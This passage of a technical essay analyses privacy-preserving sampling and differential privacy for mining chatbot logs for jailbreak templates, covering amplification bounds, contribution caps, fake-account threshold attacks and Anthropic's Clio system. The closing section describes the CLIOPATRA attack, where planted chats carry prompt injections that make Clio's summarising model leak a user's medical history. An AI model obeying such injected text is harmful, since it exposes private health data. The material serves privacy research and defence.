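Some records belong to more than one person, such as a purchase record shared by a customer and a supplier, or a conversation shared by the members of a group chat. Fang and Yi's simple sampling draws people at random and keeps a record only if everyone who contributed to it is in the sample. With a 1% sample and two people per conversation, one shared conversation in 10,000 is kept, so the developer has to multiply the result by 10,000, which also multiplies the noise. Amplification lets the developer add only about 100 times less noise, so the estimate has about 100 times as much noise as a count of everyone. For records with g owners and a sampling rate of p, the factor is 1/p^(g−1).

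Their other strategy, sample-and-explore, draws one person and keeps all the records that list this person first, including the shared ones. It repeats the draw many times and averages the noisy results. A shared record no longer needs two lucky draws, but Maria's data can now enter the analysis when the software draws one of her colleagues. Suppose that drawing any of at most d people, including Maria, can bring in her data. Then for n people and a base mechanism that ignores people without records, one draw has

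ε′ = ln(1 + (d/n)(e^(2ε) − 1))

The exponent is 2ε because replacing one draw with another removes one person's records and adds another's. After many draws, the noise in the average is about d√ln(1/δ) times the noise in an analysis of everyone, ignoring constants. If d is 20 and δ is 10⁻⁸, this factor is 86, only slightly better than the 100 for simple sampling with two people per record. With three people per record, simple sampling's factor rises to 10,000, so sample-and-explore has much less noise.

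Fang and Yi tested both strategies at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸. They counted small patterns such as triangles in three real networks, treating each node as a person, and ran standard queries on simulated business orders. In the networks, sample-and-explore was always the first to produce an estimate with an error below 100%. It was often 100 to 10,000 times faster than simple sampling, and 100 to a million times faster than full-data methods. The full-data methods could reach smaller errors, and simple sampling eventually did better than sample-and-explore on the densest network for the two simplest patterns.

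A developer might not match these results. Fang and Yi tried several limits on each person's contribution and reported the best, but choosing a limit by looking at the data isn't private. For rectangles, they also set d below the value they could prove, because the provable value would have left no amplification. They estimated totals, which is easier than finding templates nobody has listed, and left sampling individual records to future work.

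### What a cap loses

Noise can hide everything a person has written only if there is a limit on how much their writing can change the counts. The usual solution is a contribution bound, which caps the number of records each person can contribute. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, points out that with a cap of one record per person, methods built to protect single records can be used unchanged to protect whole people.

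With a cap of C templates per person, Laplace noise has to be C times as large, and the cutoff for a count of everyone becomes

T = 1 + C × ln(C/(2δ)) / ε

With the worked design's ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, a template needs about 19 users to be detected at a cap of one, 58 at a cap of three and 201 at a cap of ten.

With a cap of one, the software keeps one template per person and discards the rest. Suppose everyone who uses a certain jailbreak also uses nine others, and the software picks at random. Only a tenth of the jailbreak's users count towards it, so it needs about 190 users to reach the cutoff. Raising the cap to ten counts them all, but it also raises the cutoff, which cancels the gain. Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the cap, so using it would lower the requirement to about 100 users. For people who use a single template, a higher cap only adds noise.

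Choosing more carefully which of Maria's conversations to count helps more than raising the cap. The rule for choosing can use anything in her own history, as long as it doesn't use other people's. For instance, the software could count the conversation that a fixed misuse filter scores highest, so it would usually count a single jailbreak among 75 ordinary conversations.

The best cap is quite different for a total, such as the number of flagged conversations. Fang and Yi weigh the contributions a cap removes against the noise a higher cap adds. In their analysis of sample-and-explore, with one owner per record, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the best cap is roughly the ninth-largest contribution, so only about eight people would lose anything. In a chat log, the ninth-heaviest user might well be a program with thousands of conversations. Noise of that size may be acceptable in a total of many millions,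 but it would hide a template with 20 users.

A developer may also want stronger protection for some conversations than others, along with a limit for each person. For instance, it might set ε = 0.02 for a conversation about health, 0.1 for an ordinary one and 1 for the person as a whole. *Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows how to enforce both kinds of limit. The method discards conversations whose ε is below a chosen threshold and treats the rest as if each had exactly that ε. It then removes conversations from heavy users until each person's total fits their own limit. In tests on counts, sums and maximums, the median error was 6.6 times smaller than with the best alternative. Because the method drops the most sensitive conversations first, it suits a search for jailbreaks unless people hide them in medical questions.

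### Capping shared conversations

Capping the number of conversations per user is harder when a conversation can have several owners. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a distributed algorithm that keeps as many records as possible while ensuring that no user owns more than b of them. But this cap doesn't by itself limit how much the set of kept records changes when a user leaves the dataset.

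Suppose Maria shares a conversation with Ben, Ben shares one with Chloe, Chloe shares one with Dan, and so on. The cap is one conversation per person, and the software works along the chain from Maria's end. It keeps the first conversation, skips the second because Ben has reached his cap, keeps the third, and so ends up with all the odd-numbered conversations. Without Maria's conversation, it keeps the even-numbered ones instead. If the odd-numbered conversations contain one template and the even-numbered ones another, removing Maria's conversation replaces one template with the other in the report.

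Fang and Yi note that simple caps fail for shared records and that the methods that work need much more computation. A chatbot developer can avoid the problem by counting each prompt only toward the account that sent it. The guarantee then covers only Maria's own prompts, so it doesn't protect what her colleagues typed about her.

### Groups with the same secret

People can also share data without sharing a conversation. Suppose twenty colleagues each paste the same memo into the chatbot. If a noisy count of everyone has ε = 1 for each person, group privacy gives ε = 20 for the twenty together, which is no real protection. Sampling people at 1% lowers each person's ε to 0.017 and the group's to 20 × 0.017, or 0.34.

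For Laplace noise on a single count and δ = 0, this sum can't be improved, because very high published counts reach it. For other kinds of noise, it may be too pessimistic. At a 1% sampling rate, the chance of drawing both members of a pair is one in 10,000, and the general rule for groups doesn't use this. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) analysed sampling and group size together in *Group Privacy Amplification and Unified Amplification by Subsampling for Rényi Differential Privacy*, and proved exact bounds for Gaussian noise and for coin-flip methods. In their experiments, the new bounds were sometimes much tighter than the general rule, but the rule was already a good approximation when the base mechanism was very private and the sample was small.

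Such bounds do not keep a widely shared secret out of the report. If 200 employees paste the same confidential text and the software treats it as an item, the text will almost certainly appear in a report based on noisy counts of all users. Differential privacy allows this because removing any one employee would barely change the result. The developer needs a separate check, such as a filter that lets only likely misuse into the counts.

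### One person with many accounts

The developer sees accounts rather than the people behind them, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per account weakens to ε = 5 for someone with five accounts. That person can also make a rare sentence look common. When the worked design takes a noisy count over everyone, a sentence sent from 25 accounts has a 99.9% chance of appearing in the report, even if one person owns them all.

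Commercial operations work on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the rival laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, which used hundreds of accounts. If all 24,000 accounts had sent one template to the worked design's chatbot, the report would have shown about 24,000 users, close to the 25,900 that Do Anything Now would have at WildChat's rates. The developer would still want to know about the template, but would mistake three companies' activity for a template popular with thousands of people.

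Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A developer can use such clues to group accounts before sampling, so that each group is treated as one user with one guarantee. As with clusters of prompts, one new account must not be able to merge two groups, for example by sharing a payment card with one and a phone number with the other. Grouping by a single fixed identifier, such as a verified phone number, avoids this problem, but it doesn't link accounts that one person registered with different numbers, and it may group family members together.

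Several people may also use one account. Anthropic reports that a proxy network mixed its customers' unrelated requests with the laboratories' traffic. The account-level guarantee covers everyone behind an account together, but they count as one user. A jailbreak that spreads among a thousand customers of a single business app could therefore count only once.

### Sampling flagged chats more heavily

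A uniform sample consists mostly of harmless conversations, so a safety team with a misuse filter would rather process every flagged chat and perhaps 1% of the rest.

The amplification theorem allows different sampling rates, but the guarantee for everyone must then use the highest rate, as Miranda-Pascual and colleagues note. If the developer always includes flagged chats, p is 1 and ε′ equals ε, so the sampling adds no privacy. The method in *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* adds no noise, and all its randomness comes from the sampling. It therefore gives no differential privacy to chats that are always included, and its threshold is only a minimum count for them.

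Sampling can still strengthen privacy for people with only unflagged chats. Bun, Drechsler and colleagues (2020) show in a working paper, *Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling*, that each group gets its own amplified ε if each has its own fixed sampling rate and the developer draws people independently. With a base mechanism of ε = 1, the amplified ε is 0.017 for unflagged people sampled at 1%, and 1 for flagged people, who are always included. For hiding which group Maria belongs to, ε is the sum of the two, about 1.017.

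These figures are valid only if Maria's flag depends on her own data alone. A fixed filter that flags every chat scoring above 0.9 meets this condition, but a rule that flags the most suspicious 1% doesn't, because Maria's chat can push someone else's out of the group. Rules based on how unusual a chat is can be much worse. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues prove that if software deletes the records furthest from all the others, adding one record can change the decision for an unlimited number of records, which leaves no guarantee. Keeping only the unusual records has the same problem, since it swaps which records are kept and which are deleted.

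### Where survey designs go wrong

Statistical agencies have long used existing data to decide whom to sample. *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes* (Bun, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) examines how this affects privacy. In the paper's model, an agency designs a sample using historic data, draws it from the current population, and runs a differentially private analysis on it. The model treats the historic and current data as one dataset because they probably describe many of the same people. For a chatbot, this means last week's flags are sensitive even if the developer uses them only to set this week's sampling rates.

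Sampling can make privacy worse than no sampling when the data determines the sample size. Suppose the developer normally draws 10,000 people, but draws 50,000 when the day's flags exceed a fixed limit. One flag can change the sample size by 40,000, so a noisy count of the sample has a privacy loss of 40,000 times ε.

Ordinary sampling designs can cause smaller versions of this problem. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. Neyman allocation, a standard method for choosing the sample sizes, takes more people from large groups and from groups whose data vary more. In a simulation based on US business statistics, Bun and colleagues found that changing one business's data could raise the sample size for the group of largest businesses from 225 to 244. A noisy count of that group could then have 19 times the intended privacy loss. A safety team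 that samples more heavily from topics with varied filter scores could have the same problem.

Rounding the sample size can also matter. Ten per cent of 14 people rounds to one and ten per cent of 15 rounds to two, so one extra person doubles the sample. Bun and colleagues suggest rounding at random, so that a target of 1.4 people becomes two with a probability of 40% and one otherwise. They prove that this restores amplification if every stratum has a target of at least one person. By their formula, a 1% sample reduces an ε of 1 to 0.18. Independent draws reduce it to 0.017 and need no rounding, so they are the better choice for a developer with central logs.

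Cluster sampling draws whole groups, such as all the chats on a few topics. If the developer draws 1% of clusters and the base mechanism has ε = 1, Bun and colleagues' bounds give an ε of 0.48 for clusters of two people, 0.87 for three and 0.997 for five. The amplification nearly disappears as clusters grow because even a noisy result can show which clusters are in the sample. Taking every hundredth conversation from a list in a known order has the same weakness, since there are only a hundred possible samples. Secretly shuffling the list first solves this.

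One person's conversations also form a cluster, so if the developer samples people but adds only enough noise to hide one conversation, even a single one of Maria's conversations may get almost no amplification. Sampling randomly within each chosen cluster helps, because that second round of sampling provides its own amplification.

Safety teams may also want to use a filter's risk score as the sampling probability. Bun and colleagues show that the highest probability any chat can have limits the amplification. If no chat can have more than a 30% chance of inclusion, the best possible guarantee from a base mechanism with ε = 1 is ε = 0.42. The scores must also be fixed in advance. If the developer rescales them to reach a set sample size, one high score lowers every other chat's chance of inclusion.

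### A two-tier sample for the worked design

Suppose the filter flags 200,000 of the ten million users. The developer includes all of them and draws 1% of the others, so the software processes about 298,000 people. Each person adds one item, and a flagged item takes priority over an unflagged one.

If the developer counts both tiers together, the noise must be large enough to protect people who are always included, so the base ε is 1 and the cutoff is 18.7 sampled people. A template needs 19 users to reach the cutoff if the filter always catches it, but about 1,870 if the filter always misses it, because only 1% of its users are then in the sample.

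Separate counts for the two tiers work better. The unflagged count can use the base ε of 5.15 from the worked design, which reduces the detection size from 1,870 to 355. Each person belongs to one tier, so the guarantee for adding or removing someone is still ε = 1 overall. Changing somebody's data so that they switch tiers can affect both counts, which raises ε to 2. The developer can multiply the unflagged counts by 100 after adding the noise, since post-processing doesn't weaken the guarantee.

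The flagged tier can help even if the filter misses most of a template's users. If the filter catches 10% of them, about 190 users are enough for the template to appear in the flagged count. If it catches less than about 5%, the unflagged count is more sensitive. A noisy count of everyone would still find any template with 19 users, so the two-tier design is useful mainly when processing ten million people costs too much.

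Drawing only half of the flagged users would raise the detection size in their tier from 19 to 25 with noise. Without noise, that size would be 140 by the sample-and-threshold theorem.

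## Who can know which people were sampled

All the guarantees for sampled designs so far depend on keeping secret which people were sampled. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023) call this the "secrecy of the sample" in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, a system design from Apple. How much a leak matters depends on who learns which people were sampled and on whether the developer adds noise.

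### If someone knows that Maria is in the sample

Suppose an observer learns whether Maria was sampled. The probability that she is sampled and the report falls in some set S is p times the probability that the base mechanism, run with her data, gives a report in S. If her data were blank, it would be p times the probability without her data. The ratio of these two probabilities can still reach e^ε, because p cancels. If δ is zero, sampling therefore gives Maria no extra protection, as *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* notes in a footnote.

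If δ is not zero, a little amplification remains. The e^ε bound can fail only when Maria is in the sample, so δ shrinks to pδ. Gaussian noise has a lower ε at a larger δ, so the developer can use this reduction in δ to get a slightly smaller ε instead. In one of Talwar and colleagues' examples, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.1 gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁸, and a secret 2% sample reduces ε to 0.034. If everyone knows who is in that sample, ε falls only to about 0.85.

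The difference grows when the developer repeats the analysis. Talwar and colleagues consider 2,500 rounds of model training, each on a random 2% of devices. With a secret sample, the total ε is 0.8. Without amplification it is more than 100, or 8.3 if the calculation accounts for each device taking part in only about 2% of the rounds. The software does the same computation in every case, so the trained model is equally accurate, and the drop from 8.3 to 0.8 comes entirely from hiding which devices took part.

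When each analysis has a small privacy loss, the total ε over many analyses grows roughly with √(pT) if the samples are known and with p√T if they are secret, where p is the sampling rate and T is the number of analyses. A developer who keeps the samples secret can therefore run about 1/p times as many analyses for the same total ε, or about 100 times as many with a 1% sample.

### Readers, the developer and other users

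Sampling protects Maria from people who see only the report. They may include the public and the developer's own safety analysts, if the analysts cannot see the logs or the list of sampled accounts. The worked design, with a 10% sample and noise, gives her the full guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ against them.

That list can leak if engineers keep it for debugging or choose accounts by a fixed rule, such as taking every account whose hashed number ends in 00. Anyone who knows the rule can work out who is in the sample, and the same people will be in it every week. In Apple's design, devices send no telemetry that could show whether they took part, although Talwar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system harder to debug.

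The report can also reveal who was sampled. *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2022) studies a system that samples devices and then samples records on each device. The privacy guarantee is close to that of sampling one central dataset when each device holds only a few records, but when devices hold many, the output may show with high confidence which devices took part. A report on chat logs could similarly reveal that a heavy user was sampled if the noise hides only one conversation.

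Sampling gives Maria no protection from the developer of a hosted chatbot. The developer already has her conversations and can open them whether or not she is in the sample. An employee with access to the logs or a hacker who copies them can do the same, and a court can order the developer to hand them over. The report's ε measures only what the report reveals, and the conversations of the 90% of users who weren't sampled are still on the servers.

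A provider that leaves the text on people's phones sees less data, but it may still know who was sampled. Zhu and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" provider, which follows the protocol but may study everything it receives. In TrieHH, this provider chooses the phones for each round, so it knows the sample. Users' protection from the provider comes instead from the one-letter votes and the cryptographic sum, and the provider need not store votes after counting them. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether an efficient cryptographic protocol could also apply the threshold.

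*Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* assumes more protection. A trusted party, sealed hardware or a group of servers computing jointly applies the threshold, and the analyst sees only the result. This matters when the server uses the paper's shortcut of contacting only slightly more phones than the sample needs. Whoever runs the server can then see which phones it contacted and infer that nearly all of them took part, so the phones' own random choices about whether to take part hide very little.

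Phone owners may also be able to tell that their own phone took part. Maria learns nothing new about herself from this, but somebody with many phones learns part of the sample. Users of a hosted chatbot normally can't tell whether they were sampled, but the developer could reveal it by accident, for instance by sending warnings only to accounts whose misuse it found in the sample.

### When an attacker knows the other coin flips

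The following comparison is derived from the two theorems and is not a published result. Suppose an attacker knows the outcome of everyone's coin flip except Maria's. As usual in differential privacy, the attacker may also know everyone else's data.

With noise, Maria's privacy guarantee is just as strong if the attacker knows who else was sampled. In the proof of the amplification theorem, adding her to the sample changes the base mechanism's input by one person, whoever else is in it, so the bound holds separately for each possible group of other people. This requires sampling each person by an independent coin flip, because with a fixed-size sample the attacker could work out whether Maria was included by checking who else was. In the worked design, p = 0.1 and a base ε of 2.9 give an overall ε of 1, and it stays at 1 when the attacker knows who else was sampled. If the attacker also learns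 that Maria is in the sample, she still has the base mechanism's guarantee, under which her data can make any output at most about 18 times as likely.

Without noise, Maria is protected only by the attacker's uncertainty about which other people were sampled. The worked design with a 10% sample and no noise has a threshold of 14. Suppose the attacker knows that the sample contains exactly 13 other votes for a template. If the template appears in the report, Maria must have used it. This happens with probability 0.1 if she used the template, since that is her chance of being sampled, and never happens if she didn't. δ therefore has to be at least 0.1, which is ten million times the advertised 10⁻⁸.

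| What the attacker knows about the draw | 10% sample with noise | 10% sample without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁸ |
| Everyone's inclusion except Maria's | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁸ | δ = 0.1 |
| Everyone's inclusion, and Maria is in the sample | ε = 2.9, δ = 10⁻⁷ | No protection |

If the attacker could repeat this on ten reports with fresh samples, the chance of exposing Maria would be about 65%. If the report includes counts, the attack works with any known number of votes from 13 upwards.

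The guarantee also weakens even if the attacker knows only some of the votes. If the attacker controls *a* of the sampled votes for a template, the template appears as soon as everyone else's votes reach τ − *a*. The sample-and-threshold theorem then protects those other people only as well as a threshold of τ − *a* would. With p = 0.1 and ε = 1, each known vote makes the bound on δ about four times as large. Five known votes raise it from about three in a billion to about three in a million, and ten raise it to about four in a thousand.

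The attack works only if the attacker guesses the exact item that Maria may have used and few other people use it, since the unknown votes of a large group would hide hers. Rare items meet the second condition, and they are the ones that a threshold is supposed to protect.

### Getting 13 known votes

Opening many accounts doesn't let an attacker tell whether a count includes someone else. Suppose an attacker sends a template from 130 accounts, of which about 13 should end up in a 10% sample. If the report shows a count of 14, it could include Maria or just one more of the attacker's own accounts. By the ratio from the sample-and-threshold proof, a count of 14 is only 1.008 times as likely if she has used the template as if she hasn't. The theorem covers this case even if all the other accounts belong to the attacker, provided the attacker doesn't know how many of them were sampled.

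An attacker can learn who was sampled much more easily when the data comes from phones. If each phone flips its own coin, an attacker can modify 13 phones so that they always take part. In TrieHH the server chooses the phones, but each chosen phone can decide how to vote. With the settings for a million users, each round draws 1.2% of them, and the threshold is 15 votes. An attacker with 2,000 phones would have about 24 in an average round. In the early rounds, 15 of those phones could vote for the opening letters of a word that Maria may have typed, and in the last round exactly 14 could vote for its ending. If the server then reports the word, Maria was in the last draw and voted for it. If she did type the word, her chance of being exposed this way is about 1.2%, compared with a δ of less than one in a trillion.

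This doesn't contradict either paper's theorem. Both theorems average over the whole random draw and describe what the finished output reveals to someone who has seen none of that draw. Zhu and colleagues' curious provider has seen the whole draw, so their differential privacy guarantee doesn't apply to that provider. The trusted aggregator in *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* keeps an analyst from seeing the votes, but phone owners still know their own votes.

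With a plain threshold and no sampling, the same attack works every time. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from the browser company Brave that uses encryption to keep a value hidden until enough clients have sent it. Davidson and colleagues call attacks with fake clients "an unavoidable consequence" of threshold systems, and they try only to limit the time attackers have to carry them out. They are right about exact thresholds, but random sampling lowers the chance of exposure from certainty to p, and noise can lower it much further.

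### Hiding the draw

The most direct remedy is to draw the sample after the data has arrived, where neither users nor the developer's staff can see it. In the ideal version that Talwar and colleagues define, every device sends a message, and an aggregator includes each one at random and reveals only the total. An attacker then cannot learn how many of their own messages were counted. A hosted chatbot's developer already receives every prompt, so it can sample this way without extra uploads. The random selection could run in sealed hardware, which would also have to keep the developer from reading the sample.

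Uploading data from every phone only to discard most of it is wasteful, so Apple's proposed system lets each phone decide at random whether to take part. A phone that does splits its contribution into two random-looking parts, one for each of two servers, and sends them through a chain of relays that hide who sent them. The servers learn only the total as long as one of them is honest. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins* (Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi, 2022) also lets users decide at random whether to take part, and relies on a trusted shuffler to mix their messages.

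These designs hide from the server which people were sampled, but an attacker still knows whether their own phones took part. Apple's system still protects privacy in this case because every phone adds a little noise. If an attacker controls half of the contributions, the privacy guarantee gets worse by a factor of only about √2. To isolate one person's message, a malicious server would have to make sure that person takes part, keep out all other honest users, and fill the rest of the batch with messages it knows. Anonymous tokens that limit each device to one contribution make the last step difficult, because the server would need a separate device for each message it adds, and batches in private model training often contain thousands of contributions.

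Phones outside the sample can also send dummy reports. If they all send an encrypted zero, nobody watching the traffic can tell who took part, but Talwar and colleagues reject this for large populations because it takes as much communication as collecting everyone's data. Sending dummies only occasionally takes less communication and hides the exact number of participants. Neither approach stops an attacker from counting their own votes, so dummy reports alone can't make a threshold private if it has no noise.

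Noise can fix this if the attacker doesn't control whoever adds it. In *Prochlo*, a monitoring system from Google (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017), an intermediary applies a randomised threshold, so the size of each group stays uncertain. *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* (2020) describes a version in which the intermediary drops some reports from each group before applying a fixed threshold, which makes the group sizes differentially private. An attacker who sends 13 votes then doesn't know how many will be kept.

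For a developer with central logs, adding noise to the counts is simpler than using any of these systems. In the worked design, it also finds rarer templates than relying on the coin flips alone would at the same sampling rate.

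## Anthropic's Clio and an attack on its minimum cluster size

Clio is a system for studying chats that Anthropic introduced in December 2024 and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Like the noise-free designs, it starts from a random sample and drops groups that are too small. But it has no differential privacy guarantee, and its reports contain text that a language model writes after reading many people's chats together. The theorems about counts don't cover this text.

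### From conversations to clusters

In its paper on the system, Anthropic describes how Clio turns a random sample of conversations into a list of topics:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user is asking for. It writes at most two sentences, and its instructions tell it to leave out names and other personal details.
2. Software computes an embedding of each description and sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters.
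3. Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 random descriptions from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence summary.
5. A model rates how identifying each summary is, and Clio removes those that fail.

Because Clio groups chats by meaning, it can catch reworded copies of a jailbreak that the worked design's text matching would miss, but it may also group a rare pattern into a larger topic where it goes unnoticed. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because knowing it could help people work out how much coordinated activity would escape detection.

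Anthropic estimated in 2024 that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, of which $45 went on the first step, describing each conversation. Describing one conversation for each of the worked design's ten million users would therefore cost about $4,500, so the developer might not need to sample. Reading 75 conversations per person to find the most suspicious one would cost about $340,000, which a 1% sample would cut to about $3,400.

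### Accuracy and privacy tests

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 synthetic conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio grouped them into clusters and matched each cluster to a topic. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, its accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic suggests this was because some of the categories overlapped and Claude's evasiveness about such topics made both the clustering and the test conversations worse. The test didn't measure whether Clio can pick out a single jailbreak template, which is harder than sorting chats into broad categories such as drug manufacturing.

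For the privacy test, a model rated text from 5,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant the text could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations were rated 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the cluster summaries. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, the rating model was right 98% of the time.

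The scale measures how identifying a text is, whatever its subject. In the rating model's instructions, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5, the safest rating, because it contains no identifying details. That makes sense if readers know nothing about the user, but someone who already knows a person's age and symptoms may recognise that person in a summary that strangers could not link to anyone. The test also used ordinary conversations, so it couldn't show what happens when someone tries to extract information.

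### Finding misuse with Clio

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio". In this version, users' privacy therefore depends on access controls. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results, and designated reviewers can read conversations that the company has flagged.

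In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but in a large cluster, many accounts asked for keywords on the same topic. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure. Anthropic also found accounts reselling access to Claude. It removed all these accounts and notes that simple text matching would have missed several of the operations.

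Clio can also reveal mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Anthropic had a model score how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% of a cluster of requests for extremely sexual and violent novels. They also wrongly flagged conversations in which people asked for help with their CVs, programmers asked security questions, and players discussed the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

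Anthropic treated the model's scores as correct in this comparison. On 200 conversations that staff also rated, the model's scores had a 0.84 correlation with the staff's, so some of the apparent classifier errors may be mistakes by the scoring model. Finding classifier errors is still a good use for aggregate results, because a developer can fix a classifier without knowing who sent the conversations.

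A random sample is less useful for studying rare misuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election rules. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations, enough to suggest that such misuse was rare but too few to form a cluster or show which methods were spreading. Before the 2024 election, Anthropic had a model select conversations about US politics and then ran Clio only on those, an approach similar to the worked design's two-tier sample.

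### What Anthropic still holds

Clio processes full conversations in a restricted environment on Anthropic's servers. Only the clusters leave that environment, though a small number of staff can open individual records inside it. Clio therefore hides individual conversations from most of the analysts who use it and from readers of its reports, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data Anthropic collects. The published research excluded business customers, while safety investigations also cover some traffic from software that uses Claude directly.

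Anthropic says that differential privacy and k-anonymity are difficult to apply because Clio produces "rich textual descriptions". Anthropic instead combines several imperfect protections and tests how much private information gets through. Differential privacy is harder to apply to text than to counts. Maria's chat adds at most one to a count, so the developer knows how much noise will hide the change. But no such limit applies to how much her chat can change a paragraph that a model writes after reading it. Her chat can also shift the boundaries between clusters, which changes the other chats that the model reads.

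### The 2026 research pilot

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study conversations using Clio. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 from the chatbot Claude.ai. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All the conversations came from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis and sent back only descriptions and counts.

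Researchers can use aggregates like these to answer detailed questions. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford team (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) received 891 clusters covering 249,834 conversations, with tables showing how the answers to their 17 questions overlapped. They found, for example, that conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones.

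But the researchers couldn't check a label against the conversation behind it. They had tested each question beforehand on ten WildChat conversations. The model at first agreed with the researchers only 56% of the time, so they rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten. Ten conversations are too few to show how accurate the labels were on Claude conversations, especially since the team had adjusted the instructions to fit those ten. Anthropic says some of the pilot's questions worked on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

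Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions tend to make behaviour sound worse than it is. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, so a cluster may double in size from one week to the next because the software grouped the chats differently. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters to see what each category contains. A developer tracking jailbreaks could do the same, and add a category whenever a new template appears in the clusters.

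Anthropic's staff read every cluster before releasing it. They shared most descriptions of misuse with the researchers but withheld those that explained how people had got around the company's safeguards. In each study, the clusters they altered or removed covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations. Anthropic says it routinely passes aggregated data on rule violations to its own safety team.

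### What the outside audit tested

Anthropic also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the results. They had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and a document describing the threats Anthropic wanted to guard against. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because distinctive wording from the software had passed through every stage of Clio into the cluster's description. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how Clio writes descriptions.

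In its document, Anthropic also accepts that readers can sometimes work out numbers that Clio has suppressed. If 70 of the 100 conversations in a cluster showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, the remaining one must have shown high frustration. Sample-and-threshold counts have the same weakness when the sample size is fixed. Anthropic treats such a leak as harmful only if it exposes an identifiable person, small group or organisation, whereas differential privacy limits what the numbers reveal, regardless of what else a reader knows.

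The Imperial team received finished clusters, so they could no longer plant their own chats in the sample. Anthropic's document dismisses planting chats as impractical.

### Planting one chat fewer than the minimum

In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz built a local copy of Clio and tried to extract a medical history from it by planting chats. (Kairouz also worked on TrieHH and on Urania, a differentially private alternative to Clio.) Suppose the attacker knows Maria's age, gender and one of her symptoms, and wants to learn which of 47 diseases she has had. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size, can open some accounts, and can read the published summaries.

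If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats that resemble what Maria might have written. If her chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and appears in the report. Otherwise Clio drops the cluster. The same weakness lets 49 fake accounts reveal whether Maria has used a certain template, but here the attacker learns her medical history, because the planted chats contain prompt injections that get the summarising model to include it.

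Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on 100 synthetic medical chats, one at a time, each mixed with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. They ran Clio with four families of models:

| Models running Clio | Attacks that found a disease in the report | How often that disease was correct | Success rate if the attacker always guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% | 42% |
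| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 39% |

The paper's main result, that the attack extracts medical histories in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision, is for Qwen. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude models, which leaked least. In the last column, the attacker has a language model read all the summaries and guess the disease when they don't reveal it. Without the summaries, a model given only the age, gender and symptom guessed correctly 22% of the time.

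The attack depends on personal details getting through Clio's first step. Claude 3 Haiku, the model that Anthropic originally used there, left the disease in 49% of its descriptions. In a set of tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 summaries across the four model families revealed the disease, and the model that rates summaries in the final privacy check passed all of them. It gave more than half of them the top rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender were common information.

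The attack succeeded much less often in larger datasets, because the planted chats were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker could read the disease from the report for 26 of the 100 targets when the dataset had 1,000 other chats, 8 when it had 10,000, and 2 when it had 100,000. The pilot's samples were larger than any of these. But every disease the attack found in this test was correct, even in the largest dataset, so the few people it exposed had no protection.

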